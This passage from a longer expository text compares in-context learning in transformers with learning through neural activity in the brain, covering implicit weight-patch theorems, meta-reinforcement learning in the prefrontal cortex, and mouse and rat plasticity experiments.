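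Their experiments on linear regression give better evidence that the patches are related to learning. They gave a trained transformer a growing list of examples and calculated the patch after each one. They also trained the feed-forward weights of a copy on the same examples by gradient descent. The error fell in much the same way in both cases, and the patches pointed in nearly the same direction as the changes made by training. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer of similar size, the patches did not settle down as the context grew. So although the algebra is the same for both kinds of network, the patches behave like a learning process only in the transformer. None of these tests used language, so they don't show whether the same is true there.

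Two later papers brought the theorem closer to the models in use. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to every token position, every block and a more realistic arrangement with layer normalisation. Each position has its own rank-one patch, and the block's final bias, a vector added to its output, also needs a correction. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covered models without this bias. For a block like those in Google's Gemma models, it derived rank-one patches to two weight matrices and a change to a scaling vector. It then extended the proof to whole networks, layer by layer, and to other designs, including those of Llama, Falcon and Mistral.

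Goldwaser and colleagues also tried the patches on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights. In one test, they prompted a model for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and patched the weights. The patched model produced the same text as the original model with the prompt, and its probabilities for each token were nearly the same. The simplest form of the patch was unstable in low-precision arithmetic.

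The procedure saves no computation, because Goldwaser and colleagues first had to run the original model with the full context to record its activations, and they had to recompute the patches for every token. They note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output. In theory, patching the last layer alone would be enough. They spread small rank-one patches over all the layers partly because such patches are minimal and easier to interpret. The location of the "weight change" is therefore the analyst's choice, and a neuroscientist can't use the theorem to work out where to look for one.

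This suggests a stricter test for a weight change, which should exist before the query arrives and apply to whatever query comes next. Fast weights in linear attention pass this test, and so do the two matrices of an ordinary cache, although the softmax between them makes the readout nonlinear. The implicit patch fails it, so most of the case for comparing a cache with synapses must rest on the cache itself.

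### Where a brain might keep the same information

A brain might hold the context in neural firing and use it to change how strongly neurons respond to their other inputs. Neuroscientists call this gain modulation. Large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex receive input on separate sets of branches. Input to the upper branches, which may carry context, can make a neuron respond more steeply to input on the lower ones. If one signal sets the gain for another, the neuron multiplies the two, as a synapse multiplies its input by its strength.

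Capone and Falorsi (2026), in *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses*, built simulated networks on this principle. One network calculates changes to a set of "virtual weights", which are the activities of neurons, and another uses those weights to produce a response. The researchers first trained the networks to imitate an ordinary learning algorithm, then kept all the synapses fixed. This is a more biological version of the fixed-weight learners that Cotter and Conwell described.

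In one test, the networks chose repeatedly among ten options, half of which gave a reward 95% of the time. The good options switched from the even-numbered ones to the odd-numbered ones after pretraining, and the networks had to discover this with their synapses fixed. Networks with gain modulation did about as well as the learning algorithm they had imitated, and often learned from fewer choices. Networks without it failed to adapt to the new options. With the same approach, a simulated agent found hidden targets in places not used in pretraining.

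Capone and Falorsi argue that activity has an advantage over synapses because a synapse can use only the information that reaches it, while signals can travel through the network. Their example is a card-sorting task in which the correct rule switches without warning from matching by colour to matching by shape. A network that gives colour a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 0 still chooses by colour after the switch and gets no reward. A standard synaptic rule changes only the connection that was active, so colour drops to 0, shape stays at 0, and the next choice is a guess. A rule that keeps the sum of the two weights constant lowers colour to 0 and raises shape to 1, so the network learns the new rule after one error. This requires each weight to respond to signals about both features, which is easy if the weights are activities. But much of the benefit comes from the constant sum, which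 builds in the knowledge that exactly one rule is right at a time. The simulations show that a circuit could learn this way, but not whether any brain circuit does.

A second possibility is short-term plasticity. According to theories of "activity-silent" working memory, a burst of firing strengthens some synapses for a few seconds, so the brain can keep an item in mind while the neurons involved are mostly quiet. A later input that passes through those synapses brings the item back. Models of attention with short-term Hebbian synapses closely resemble the fast-weight matrix because they also store an association by strengthening the connections between active cells, and Finkbeiner and Neftci's chip shows that local rules can do this. However, the best-known kind of short-term strengthening depends mainly on how active the sending neuron has been, regardless of which cells it contacts. It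 can mark "trastin" as recent, but linking "trastin" with "green" requires a change that depends on both the sending and receiving neurons.

The third candidate is the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that rapidly records individual episodes. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), which presents a theory of social behaviour, compares a model's trained weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly, and in-context learning to the hippocampus together with working memory. It compares fine-tuning, which is further training on new material, to the replay of memories during sleep that gradually teaches the neocortex. It also cites Whittington and colleagues (2021) for the finding that a transformer's attention is equivalent to a prominent model of how the hippocampus and cortex interact.

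The comparison fits some features of the cache well, since the cache keeps a separate record of each token after one exposure and a query retrieves records by similarity. But Leibo and colleagues' model of a person has both a store of past episodes, which they match with the hippocampus, and a temporary workspace, which they match with activity across the cortex. The model retrieves a few relevant episodes from the store into the workspace. The text in a prompt is closer to the workspace, and the cache has features of both.

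### Observations that would separate them

These possibilities lead to different expectations about what an experimenter would find in an animal that has just learned something from context.

| Where the context is | Can firing between trials reveal it? | After a brief silencing of the circuit | After an hour without practice | If lasting plasticity is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing activity, including gain modulation | Yes | Lost | Kept only if the activity continues | Learning continues |
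| Short-term synaptic change | Not until a new input arrives | Kept | Lost | Learning continues |
| Synapses in the hippocampus | Mainly during recall | Kept | Kept | Learning fails |

Capone and Falorsi simulated the first of these observations. A four-legged robot had to walk down a corridor and then turn left or right to reach a target, whose side it could learn only by experience. Each trial began with a straight walk, so the robot did not yet need to know the side. Even then, the researchers could read the target's side from the network's activity if the robot had learned through virtual weights, but not if it had learned through synaptic changes.

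In an animal, the result would be harder to interpret. Neurons are never completely quiet, and their background firing passes through whatever synapses have changed, so a synaptic memory could leave traces in activity before a trial. An experimenter who finds no trace of the context in activity may also have recorded too few neurons. Delivering a neutral stimulus between trials would help. If the context can be read from activity only after the stimulus, it was probably stored in synapses, but if it was readable all along and disappears when the circuit is silenced, it was probably stored in firing.

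The last column matters for interpreting experiments that block plasticity in mice. If learning survives the block, that is evidence against the memory being stored in lasting synaptic change at the blocked site. It does not show that the memory was stored in firing, because a drug that prevents long-term potentiation may leave short-term plasticity intact.

### What the choice changes

If the brain's counterpart of a transformer's cache is ongoing activity, a transformer is a fair model of learning without any synaptic change, at least within a session. If it is short-term plasticity, the claim that activity can substitute for lasting synaptic change holds only in a looser sense, because the activity works by temporarily altering synapses. If it is the hippocampus, in-context learning is a model of fast synaptic learning, and transformers are no longer evidence that activity can substitute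 for synaptic change in a brain.

This choice matters less for the prefrontal theory, because its models are recurrent networks, which have no growing matrix of keys and values. Even if the transformer's cache is best understood as a set of synapses, the quadratic learner of 2001 and the networks of Klos and colleagues would still show that a circuit can learn through its activity.

Critics of static architectures face a problem whether a transformer's cache counts as connections or activity. If it counts as connections, the transformer's connections change with every token it reads, so an argument against systems whose connections never change does not apply. If it counts as activity, the transformer is a fixed-weight network that learns new tasks, which is a counterexample to any claim that fixed weights rule out learning after training. Critics can avoid this problem by objecting instead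 to the cache's limits, such as its size, its usual disposal at the end of a session, or how well it generalises. Experiments can test these objections however the cache is classified.

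## The prefrontal cortex as a learner trained by dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release. On the standard account of how animals learn from reward, brief rises and falls in its release signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a person, animal or machine can improve its choices by trial and error. In the simplest version, the learner keeps a value for each option and corrects it after every outcome:

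new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

If a lever has a value of 0.5 and then gives a reward of 1, the error is 0.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the value to 0.55. According to this account, the dopamine signal makes this correction in the brain by changing synapses in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. Lee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) note in *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* that such learning usually takes many repetitions and adapts slowly when circumstances change, whereas people can often learn from a single observation.

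Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track which option an animal just chose, whether the choice paid off and what each option is now worth, and their firing changes from trial to trial. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, who set out the prefrontal theory in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), pointed out that the brain therefore seems to have two complete systems for learning from reward, one that changes synapses and one that works through activity. It is not obvious why an animal would need both.

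Other researchers had suggested that dopamine drives model-free learning, which repeats actions that have been rewarded, while the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how the task works. But experimenters then found that dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of the task. Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed instead that the dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to be a learner in its own right.

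### Harlow's learning sets

Psychologists had seen slow learning produce fast learning long before. In 1949, Harry Harlow reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The experimenter shuffled the objects' positions between trials and replaced both objects after a few trials. A monkey could only guess on the first trial with each new pair, but from then on it could find the food by staying with its first choice if that object had hidden food and switching if it hadn't.

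Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 such problems. On the first eight, they were right on the second trial 52% of the time, about chance. On the last 112, they were right more than 90% of the time. Harlow called this a learning set, and concluded that the monkeys had acquired "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem". *Learning to Learn*, an encyclopedia entry by Thomas, cites a 1984 assessment of Harlow's article as one of the most widely cited in the literature on animal behaviour.

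The outer loop ran over hundreds of problems and the inner loop over a few trials. *Structure learning in action* divides the learning in much the same way. Across problems, the monkeys learned the structure of the task, that one object always brings a reward and the other never does, so within a problem they only had to find out which object was which.

Varied training seems to have helped monkeys solve new problems. Medin describes an experiment in which Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects, and they then did no better on new problems than untrained monkeys. In another experiment, Riopelle used only four objects but paired them in every combination and varied which one was correct. After 216 problems, the monkeys did very well on new objects. A monkey that always finds food under the same object can remember that object and needs no general method, but the memory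 is useless if the correct object keeps changing.

Medin doubted that the monkeys had grasped an abstract rule. He favoured a simpler explanation, in which a monkey uses the reward it expects from an object as a cue, and the habit of following that cue carries over to new objects. On this account, the monkey still has to form its expectation about a new object in one trial and keep it until the next. Harlow's results show that practice made the monkeys learn quickly, but not where in the brain they held that expectation.

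### Three premises and a second algorithm

Wang and Kurth-Nelson started from three premises, each of which other researchers had already proposed. The first is that the prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the thalamus and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. This network receives information about what the animal perceives, what it just did and what reward followed, and it produces an action and an estimate of how much reward to expect. The second premise is that dopamine carries a reward prediction error that gradually adjusts the synapses throughout this network. The third is that animals face a stream of related tasks, so what they learn in one partly applies to the next.

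Wang and Kurth-Nelson argued that when all three conditions hold, slow changes to the synapses give the network a second reinforcement learning algorithm, which runs entirely in its activity. Cotter and Conwell had already proved that a network with fixed weights can run a learning algorithm. Wang and Kurth-Nelson added the claims that training on reward will find suitable weights and that this could explain how the prefrontal cortex works.

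Two groups had tried the method in artificial networks in 2016. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, adapted the 2001 approach of Hochreiter and colleagues. The new networks received only their previous action and its reward, rather than the previous correct answer, so they had to find good actions themselves. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is named for using one reinforcement learning algorithm to produce another. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RL² updates its weights only after several attempts at each task.

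### One episode with two levers

The simplest test is a two-armed bandit. The network chooses repeatedly between two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own hidden probability and otherwise gives nothing. Wang and colleagues (2016) kept the two probabilities fixed for an episode of 100 choices, then drew new ones at random between 0 and 1 for the next episode.

At the start of an episode, the researchers reset the network's activity. Anything it retains from earlier episodes is in its weights, which can hold general knowledge about levers but nothing about these two. The network outputs a probability of choosing each lever, and the program uses those probabilities to pick one. If it picks the left lever and is rewarded, the network's inputs at the next step are its last action (left), the last reward (1) and the trial number. These inputs combine with the activity left over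 from the previous step to produce a new pattern of activity and a new pair of probabilities.

An ideal learner's activity has to carry the number of successes and failures for each lever, or something equivalent. For a lever that has given a reward s times and failed f times, the best estimate of its chance of giving a reward is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The estimate for both levers therefore starts at 1/2. If the left lever gives a reward, its estimate rises to 2/3, and if it then fails once, its estimate returns to 1/2.

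Suppose the left lever has given a reward on six of ten tries, for an estimated reward probability of 0.58, and the network hasn't tried the right lever. Choosing left again would earn more on average in the next trial. But there is a 42% chance that the right lever's reward probability is higher than 0.58, and with 90 choices left, finding a better lever would make up for any rewards lost on a few tries. If only one choice remained, there would be no reason to experiment. A good learner should therefore explore early and settle later, and take longer to settle when the levers are close. The trained networks did this, moving from trying both levers to favouring one, and doing so more slowly when the reward probabilities were 60% and 40% than when they were 75% and 25%.

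The network learned this strategy in training. The outer algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the reward collected over whole episodes, and weights that cause the network to try both levers early tend to collect more. After 20,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and ran 300 new episodes. They chose the best five of 100 training configurations on half of these test episodes and scored them on the other half. The networks lost less reward than two standard methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than Gittins indices, which are close to the best possible strategy for such problems. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, because with frozen weights a reward can affect the next choice only through the input.

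Duan and colleagues obtained similar results with up to 50 levers. Over 100 choices among five levers, their networks earned an average of 78.7, compared with 78.3 for an approximate Gittins method and 49.9 for random choice. Over 500 choices among 50 levers, they earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins method. To find the cause of this shortfall, Duan and colleagues trained the same type of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it matched the method on new problems. The network's activity could therefore carry out the better strategy, but the slow algorithm had failed to find it.

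A learned algorithm can also use regularities that a general one ignores. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of levers whose reward probabilities always added up to one, so a failure on the left lever was evidence that the right one was better. These networks did better on such pairs than networks trained on unrelated levers, but worse when the levers were unrelated.

Another task had 11 levers and allowed five choices. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the lever worth 5. Trying the eleventh lever first gives up some immediate reward, since it gives 0.55 on average and a random choice among the others gives 1.4. But a learner that does so can collect 5 on each of the remaining four choices, for an average total of 20.55, whereas searching the ten levers one by one earns an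 average of 11. The trained network chose the eleventh lever first and then went straight to the best one.

### Simulating experiments on animals and people

Wang and Kurth-Nelson then simulated six experiments or groups of experiments, most of them with a network of 48 LSTM units. They used reinforcement learning to train the network on versions of each task, and froze its weights before testing it.

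The first simulation addressed the puzzle about prefrontal firing. Monkeys had looked at one of two targets to earn juice, and a target became more likely to give juice the longer they left it alone. In the simulation, a target with baseline probability p gave a reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of trials since its last use. If p is 10%, the chance of reward rises to 47% when n reaches five. Both the monkeys and the network divided their choices roughly in proportion to the reward each target yielded, and the network did so even for baseline probabilities absent from its training.

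Individual units in the network encoded the previous choice, the previous reward, the combination of the two and the current value of an option. Tsutsui and colleagues had found the same variables in the monkeys' prefrontal neurons. This match is encouraging but not very surprising, because a network that solves the task with frozen weights has to represent its recent history in its activity.

The second simulation is more informative because it concerns how the network learns. Behrens and colleagues had asked people to choose between two options whose chances of reward were steady for long periods and then began to switch. People adjusted their estimates faster when the chances were switching. Faster adjustment is useful then because old estimates soon become wrong. Under the formula for updating values, if an option's chance of reward drops from 80% to 20%, a learner with a learning rate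 of 0.1 will, on average, still estimate it at about 55% after five tries, while a learner with a rate of 0.4 will estimate it at about 25%. In steady periods, a high rate is worse because each lucky or unlucky outcome moves the estimate too much.

The network also learned faster when the environment was volatile. Wang and Kurth-Nelson measured its learning rate by fitting the updating formula to its choices, ten trials at a time. They found that 37% of its units tracked volatility, much as activity in part of the prefrontal cortex had in the human experiment. They noted that the network's learning rates were orders of magnitude above 0.00005, the rate of the algorithm that had trained its weights. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the network's rate is the fraction of a prediction error that it adds to an estimate, while the training rate scales a change to a weight. The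 stronger evidence of a separate algorithm is that the network kept adjusting its speed of learning after the training rate had become zero.

### Dopamine signals that reflect the task

The standard account has trouble explaining an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, in which monkeys were rewarded for looking at one of two targets but not the other, and the roles sometimes swapped without warning. After a monkey looked at the previously rewarded target and got nothing, its dopamine neurons responded to the next appearance of the other target as if it had already become valuable. The monkey had inferred one target's value from what happened to the other. If each target had its own stored value, the second target's value should have stayed low until the monkey tried it.

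In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's model, the recurrent network supplies the prediction used to compute the reward prediction error. The network's activity at the start of each trial showed which target was currently rewarded, and it flipped abruptly after a reversal. The predicted values of both targets therefore changed together, and the error signal changed with them. In recordings from monkeys, dopamine responses to inferred changes in value were smaller than responses to experienced changes, but the model showed no such difference. Recordings from the lateral habenula, a region that influences dopamine neurons, were closer to the model.

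The fourth simulation used the two-step task, which psychologists designed to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. The learner chooses between two actions. Action A leads to state 1 with 80% probability and state 2 with 20%, and these probabilities are reversed for action B. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these reward probabilities occasionally swap.

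Suppose the learner chooses A, lands in state 2 by an unusual transition, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner will be more likely to repeat A, because A was followed by reward. A model-based learner will infer that state 2 seems to be the better state and that B is more likely to lead there. If state 2 really is the better state, B leads to reward 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and A does so 26% of the time.

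Rats and people show signs of model-based learning in this task, and so did the network, even though its training algorithm was model-free. Its prediction errors also matched those of a model-based algorithm, with an r² of 0.89 (1 would mean that one set of errors perfectly predicted the other). Model-based and model-free errors are correlated, so Wang and Kurth-Nelson removed the shared part from the model-free errors and compared the remainder with the network's errors. The r² was then less than 0.000001. This analysis used 30 test episodes from one of eight trained networks.

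This result calls for caution because the people in the original brain-imaging study showed a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, whereas the network was purely model-based, and because it is unclear what the network was doing internally. In 2016, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern of choices on a similar task and suspected that their network was a model-free system that represented the task in a helpful way. In 2018, Wang and Kurth-Nelson analyzed the effects of outcomes several trials back, which they say rules out one such model-free explanation. Either way, the network's choices took the task's structure into account while its weights were frozen, which is what matters for learning through activity.

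### Harlow's task on a screen

In the fifth simulation, Wang and Kurth-Nelson replaced Harlow's objects with photographs on a simulated screen. The network had to turn its view towards one of two images, and it gained or lost 1 point for its choice. Each pair of images lasted six trials, and the test used images that had never appeared in training. The best networks guessed on the first trial and were then almost always right, like Harlow's experienced monkeys. They did equally well when the unrewarded image was new on every trial, so they had to remember which image was good or bad and could not rely on seeing the same pair again.

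Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curves are averages over those 14. The other 36 had the same design and training but different random starting points. Training on reward can therefore produce one-trial learning, but in this set-up it usually didn't. The 2016 paper suggests that the network's design is part of the reason. On a similar task, 43% of networks with two stacked LSTMs reached top performance, compared with 26% of those with one.

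The successful networks also needed far more practice than Harlow's monkeys, which went from guessing to over 90% correct within 344 problems. The comparison is partly unfair because the networks first had to learn to see, face the screen and look at a central cross. But even after their choices rose above chance, they typically needed another 4,875 episodes to reach their best performance, and the slowest needed 82,760.

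### Dopamine as an input to activity

In the standard account, dopamine affects later choices by changing synapses. The sixth simulation explored another route, which greatly affects how to interpret experiments. A network with fixed weights can learn from reward only if information about the reward reaches its activity. In a brain, that information could come from the taste of juice or from dopamine itself.

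Stopper and colleagues offered rats a choice between a safe lever that always gave a small reward and a risky lever that sometimes gave a large one. When they blocked dopamine release as the large reward arrived, the rats chose the risky lever less often. When they triggered dopamine release after the risky lever gave no reward, the rats chose it more often. The obvious interpretation is that the artificial signals strengthened or weakened synapses as natural ones would.

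Wang and Kurth-Nelson built a version of their model in which one network estimated value and a second chose actions, receiving the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. The safe lever always gave a reward of 1. The risky lever gave 4 with a probability of 12.5% in some episodes and 50% in others, for an average of 0.5 or 2. The network made ten forced choices, which sampled both levers, and then 20 free ones. To imitate the block, the researchers subtracted 4 from the error signal whenever the risky lever gave a reward. To imitate the stimulation, they added 1 whenever it didn't. With every weight frozen, the network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' had, because the altered signal gave it false information about the outcomes of its choices.

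A change in preference after dopamine manipulation is therefore not proof of synaptic learning. The rats' behaviour is what one would expect whether dopamine changed synapses or only activity, and the simulation doesn't favour either explanation. In DeepMind's announcement of the paper, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) went further and wrote that the frozen-weight results show that dopamine-like reward also "conveys and encodes important information about abstract task and rule structure". That is true of the reward signal in their networks, but it is still a hypothesis about the brain.

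### What the simulations leave open

The simulations show that the three premises are sufficient: a recurrent network trained on reward over related tasks can learn through its activity, and the result can resemble several kinds of animal and human data. The range of matches is more impressive because Wang and Kurth-Nelson aimed to reproduce robust qualitative effects and did not fit the model's parameters to the data. But a different mechanism, such as rapid synaptic change, might produce the same behaviour, so the matches are a good reason to test the theory but cannot replace the test.

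The most obvious biological difficulty is that the researchers adjusted the weights by backpropagation through time, which traces errors back through as many as 100 to 300 earlier steps. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications*, acknowledged that neuroscientists do not know whether brains implement backpropagation or how they could, though some have proposed possible circuits. The prefrontal theory doesn't strictly need backpropagation, since its second premise requires only reward-driven changes that improve the network. But a cruder, more realistic rule might not find the same inner algorithm. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, even a powerful outer algorithm did not find the best inner algorithm the network could run.

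The simulated networks also used gated LSTM units. Wang and Kurth-Nelson replied that the effect needs only recurrence, that other researchers had modelled prefrontal learning without such gates, and that the striatum may gate activity in a similar way by controlling what enters prefrontal circuits. Networks without gates can learn through activity, as those of Klos and colleagues did, but the first point is weaker than it sounds because ordinary training may have trouble producing such networks, as it did for Hochreiter and colleagues in 2001.

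Another objection is that the model treats the whole prefrontal cortex, together with the striatum and thalamus, as one network. In the brain, different regions seem to do different jobs. The anterior cingulate cortex tracks volatility, for example, while the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is more closely associated with model-based choice. Wang and Kurth-Nelson presented the single network as a simplification and left the division of labour for later work. The simplification also affects what "frozen weights" means, because freezing the model's network stops learning in the striatum as well as the cortex. The standard account puts reward learning in the striatum, where synapses could keep changing throughout a real session. An animal might therefore learn through activity in one area and synaptic change in another.

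Botvinick and colleagues answered the objection that the networks need too much training by pointing out that people bring a lifetime of experience to each new problem, and that newer methods need less data. This is a good reply for tasks like the two-step task, in which adults can use general knowledge about choices and consequences. It works less well for Harlow's experiment, because the monkeys started out poor at the task and became good at it within a few hundred problems. Whatever earlier experience they had, their outer loop was much more efficient than the networks'.

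The monkeys also remembered more than the model could. Later experiments contradicted Harlow's doubt that they would do much better than chance if they met an old problem again. According to Medin's review, one group of young monkeys did better than chance on the first trial of 90 problems that the experimenters accidentally repeated a month later, although the monkeys had originally seen each one for only six trials. Four other monkeys, after extensive training on 72 pairs of objects, were 90% correct when tested 30 to 210 days later. The simulated network resets its activity after every problem and has frozen weights during the test, so it would have no memory of an old pair.

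Those monkeys must have stored something about individual objects, presumably in synapses. Activity could still have carried the answer from the first trial to the second, because a brain could hold the information in firing for immediate use and also write it into synapses for later. But synaptic change can accompany fast learning even in the task that best illustrates the theory, so finding such change doesn't show that the animal needed it to learn quickly. Wang and Kurth-Nelson listed the interaction between their mechanism and episodic memory, the memory of particular events, as an open question.

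### The theory's predictions

Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed several ways to test their account. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to use knowledge of a task, disrupting brief dopamine signals during an animal's initial training should interfere with the development of model-based behaviour. If the information about task structure in dopamine signals comes from the prefrontal cortex, damaging or silencing the prefrontal cortex or connected parts of the striatum should remove that information. They also suggested using the activity of the model's units to predict what neurons do in animals performing the same tasks.

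These experiments would test how the dopamine system and the prefrontal cortex depend on each other, but they would not show where a trained animal stores what it learns within a session, because a prefrontal cortex that stored recent outcomes in rapidly changing synapses could supply dopamine neurons with the same predictions. A more direct test is to block lasting synaptic change in the prefrontal cortex. If the theory is right, this should prevent an untrained animal from becoming a good learner, but a trained animal should still learn from reward within each session. Hattori and colleagues tried this in mice in 2023.

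## Animal experiments that separate activity from synaptic change

In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues blocked the strengthening of synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. They did this first in mice that were still learning a task and then in mice that had mastered it.

The mice chose between two water spouts by licking left or right. On each trial, a computer could load a drop of water into either spout, with a probability of 60% on one side and 10% on the other, or 52.5% and 17.5%. A drop stayed there until the mouse collected it. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal, so the mice had to use their recent rewards to work out where to lick.

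Within a session, the mice shifted towards the side that had recently been rewarded, and they got better at this over weeks of training. Hattori and colleagues measured the improvement by predicting each choice from the choices and rewards of the previous five trials. As training went on, recent rewards predicted the next choice more strongly.

The researchers also trained recurrent networks on the task. These had 100 simple units without gates, which partly answers the objection that earlier models relied on LSTM units. Their weights changed only between sessions of 500 trials, so within a session they could learn only through activity. The researchers chose this schedule because networks whose weights change after every trial learn through the weight changes instead. Synapses in a living brain can change at any time, so the networks can't show whether a mouse learns through activity or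 through synaptic change.

### Blocking the strengthening of synapses

Synapses need an enzyme called CaMKII to strengthen. Hattori and colleagues used a virus to make orbitofrontal neurons in mice produce a protein that inhibits CaMKII under blue light. The inhibitor stops new strengthening but leaves in place any strengthening from earlier training.

The researchers first checked that the tool worked. In slices of orbitofrontal cortex, they stimulated dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit. This made the spines swell, but not when the blue light was on. In the motor cortex of live mice, the light also reduced the growth of spines while the animals learned to press a lever.

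In the main experiment, five mice had the inhibitor and five littermates did not. All ten received three seconds of blue light after every choice for 30 sessions, and the person training them did not know which mice had the inhibitor. The groups performed similarly for the first five days. After that, the mice with the inhibitor chose the better side less often than their littermates and relied less on recent rewards. They were just as engaged in the task, and their neurons fired normally.

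This result could mean that the block slowed the mice in becoming good learners, or that it stopped them from updating their preferences within each session. Either would make recent rewards a poor predictor of the next choice. To test which, the researchers trained another five mice without the inhibiting light until their behaviour had been stable for a week, then alternated ten sessions with the light and ten without it. The light had no detectable effect on the mice's performance or their use of recent rewards. Blocking CaMKII therefore interfered with acquiring the skill but apparently not with using it, as the theory predicts.

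The first half of this result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract calls the plasticity necessary for learning across sessions, but the treated mice still learned, only more slowly. The inhibitor may have reached too few neurons, or plasticity elsewhere may have made up for the loss. It is also unclear how the statistical model grouped the data. One comparison between the groups has a P value of about one in 60 million, which is surprisingly small for ten mice. The Methods section describes a model that groups the data by training day but not by mouse, which would count 15 sessions from one mouse as 15 independent observations. According to a figure caption, however, the model grouped the data by mouse. If the Methods section is correct, the P values overstate the certainty.

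The second half depends on a null result in five mice, so a small loss of learning could have gone unnoticed. The same light did have an effect in the first experiment, which offers some reassurance, but that effect took more than five sessions to appear. It shows that the light can disrupt slow, cumulative change, but not that it would disrupt a fast synaptic change that lasts a few trials.

The block also spared forms of plasticity that do not need CaMKII, including short-term plasticity, as Hattori and colleagues acknowledge. It acted in only one region. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reports signals about the value of actions in the striatum, several frontal areas and the hippocampus of rats, and any of these regions might store what an expert mouse learns during a session.

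### Silencing the same region

Hattori and colleagues also tested whether expert mice need activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. They used red light to excite inhibitory neurons there, which suppressed the neurons around them. The light came on in about 13% of trials and lasted for nearly all of the time between one choice and the next. With the region suppressed, recent rewards had almost no influence on the next choice in six expert mice. The mice instead relied on a preference for one side that was unrelated to rewards and drifted slowly over days. The red light made no significant difference in five control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

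The mice therefore needed orbitofrontal activity to use what they had learned, but this does not show that the activity stored it. Their recovery after the silencing suggests that this activity was not the only store. The silencing affected only the next choice, and on the following trials the mice largely went back to using their reward history. If orbitofrontal firing had been the only record of past rewards, more than six seconds of silence should have erased it, and one new outcome could not have replaced several lost ones. Either some of the firing survived the light, or the record was also somewhere else.

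One candidate is the synapses from orbitofrontal neurons to the striatum. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex would make a memory stored in these synapses temporarily unusable without destroying it. The CaMKII inhibitor might not have affected them, because it was in the orbitofrontal neurons, and strengthening these synapses depends largely on the striatal neurons that receive the signals. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the expert mice's learning, the effect of silencing and their recovery. If it is correct, the mice learned through synaptic change after all.

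### Recording while animals learn

Recordings can show what information neurons carry and how it changes with training. Hattori and colleagues imaged orbitofrontal neurons in seven mice and could read the values of the two sides from their activity throughout the trial, up to the next choice. As the mice improved, two of the three value signals they tracked became stronger, and the activity patterns that carried the signals became more stable across sessions. A region that keeps values in its activity should show these changes, but a region that keeps them in synapses might too, because synaptic storage can also leave traces in firing.

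Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats as they learned a new rule about rewards. The rats searched a maze with three patches, each containing two food ports that gave a reward with a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%. For the first week or two, a rat could do well by favouring whichever patch had recently given rewards most often. The researchers then introduced depletion, so that a patch's ports became less likely to give a reward with each return visit while the rat stayed there, and recovered only after it moved to another patch.

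On the first day of the new rule, the rats tended to stay in a patch until the food ran out. By days five to seven, they were leaving good patches earlier, briefly visiting a poorer one and then going back. They often went back even when they had just found food in the poorer one, which an animal that only repeats rewarded choices would not usually do. Sun and colleagues fitted a model to the rats' choices that included a depletion factor, which equals 1 for an animal that ignores the rule. The fitted value started close to 1 and fell to about 0.8, the true value.

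The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time and looked for activity that reflected how attractive it was to switch patches. On average, single neurons carried this information about as strongly late in learning as at the start. But as learning progressed, the activity of the whole population evolved differently during a trial. Averaging across neurons can hide this change, because the same neurons can contribute just as strongly while combining differently.

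Two of the changes matched the new rule. When a rat re-entered a patch it had depleted earlier, the population's signal for leaving dropped before the rat found out whether the port would give a reward. This drop was modest at first and became much larger with learning in three of the four rats. Early in learning, a reward lowered the signal, but later the signal rose even after a reward, consistent with the patch running out.

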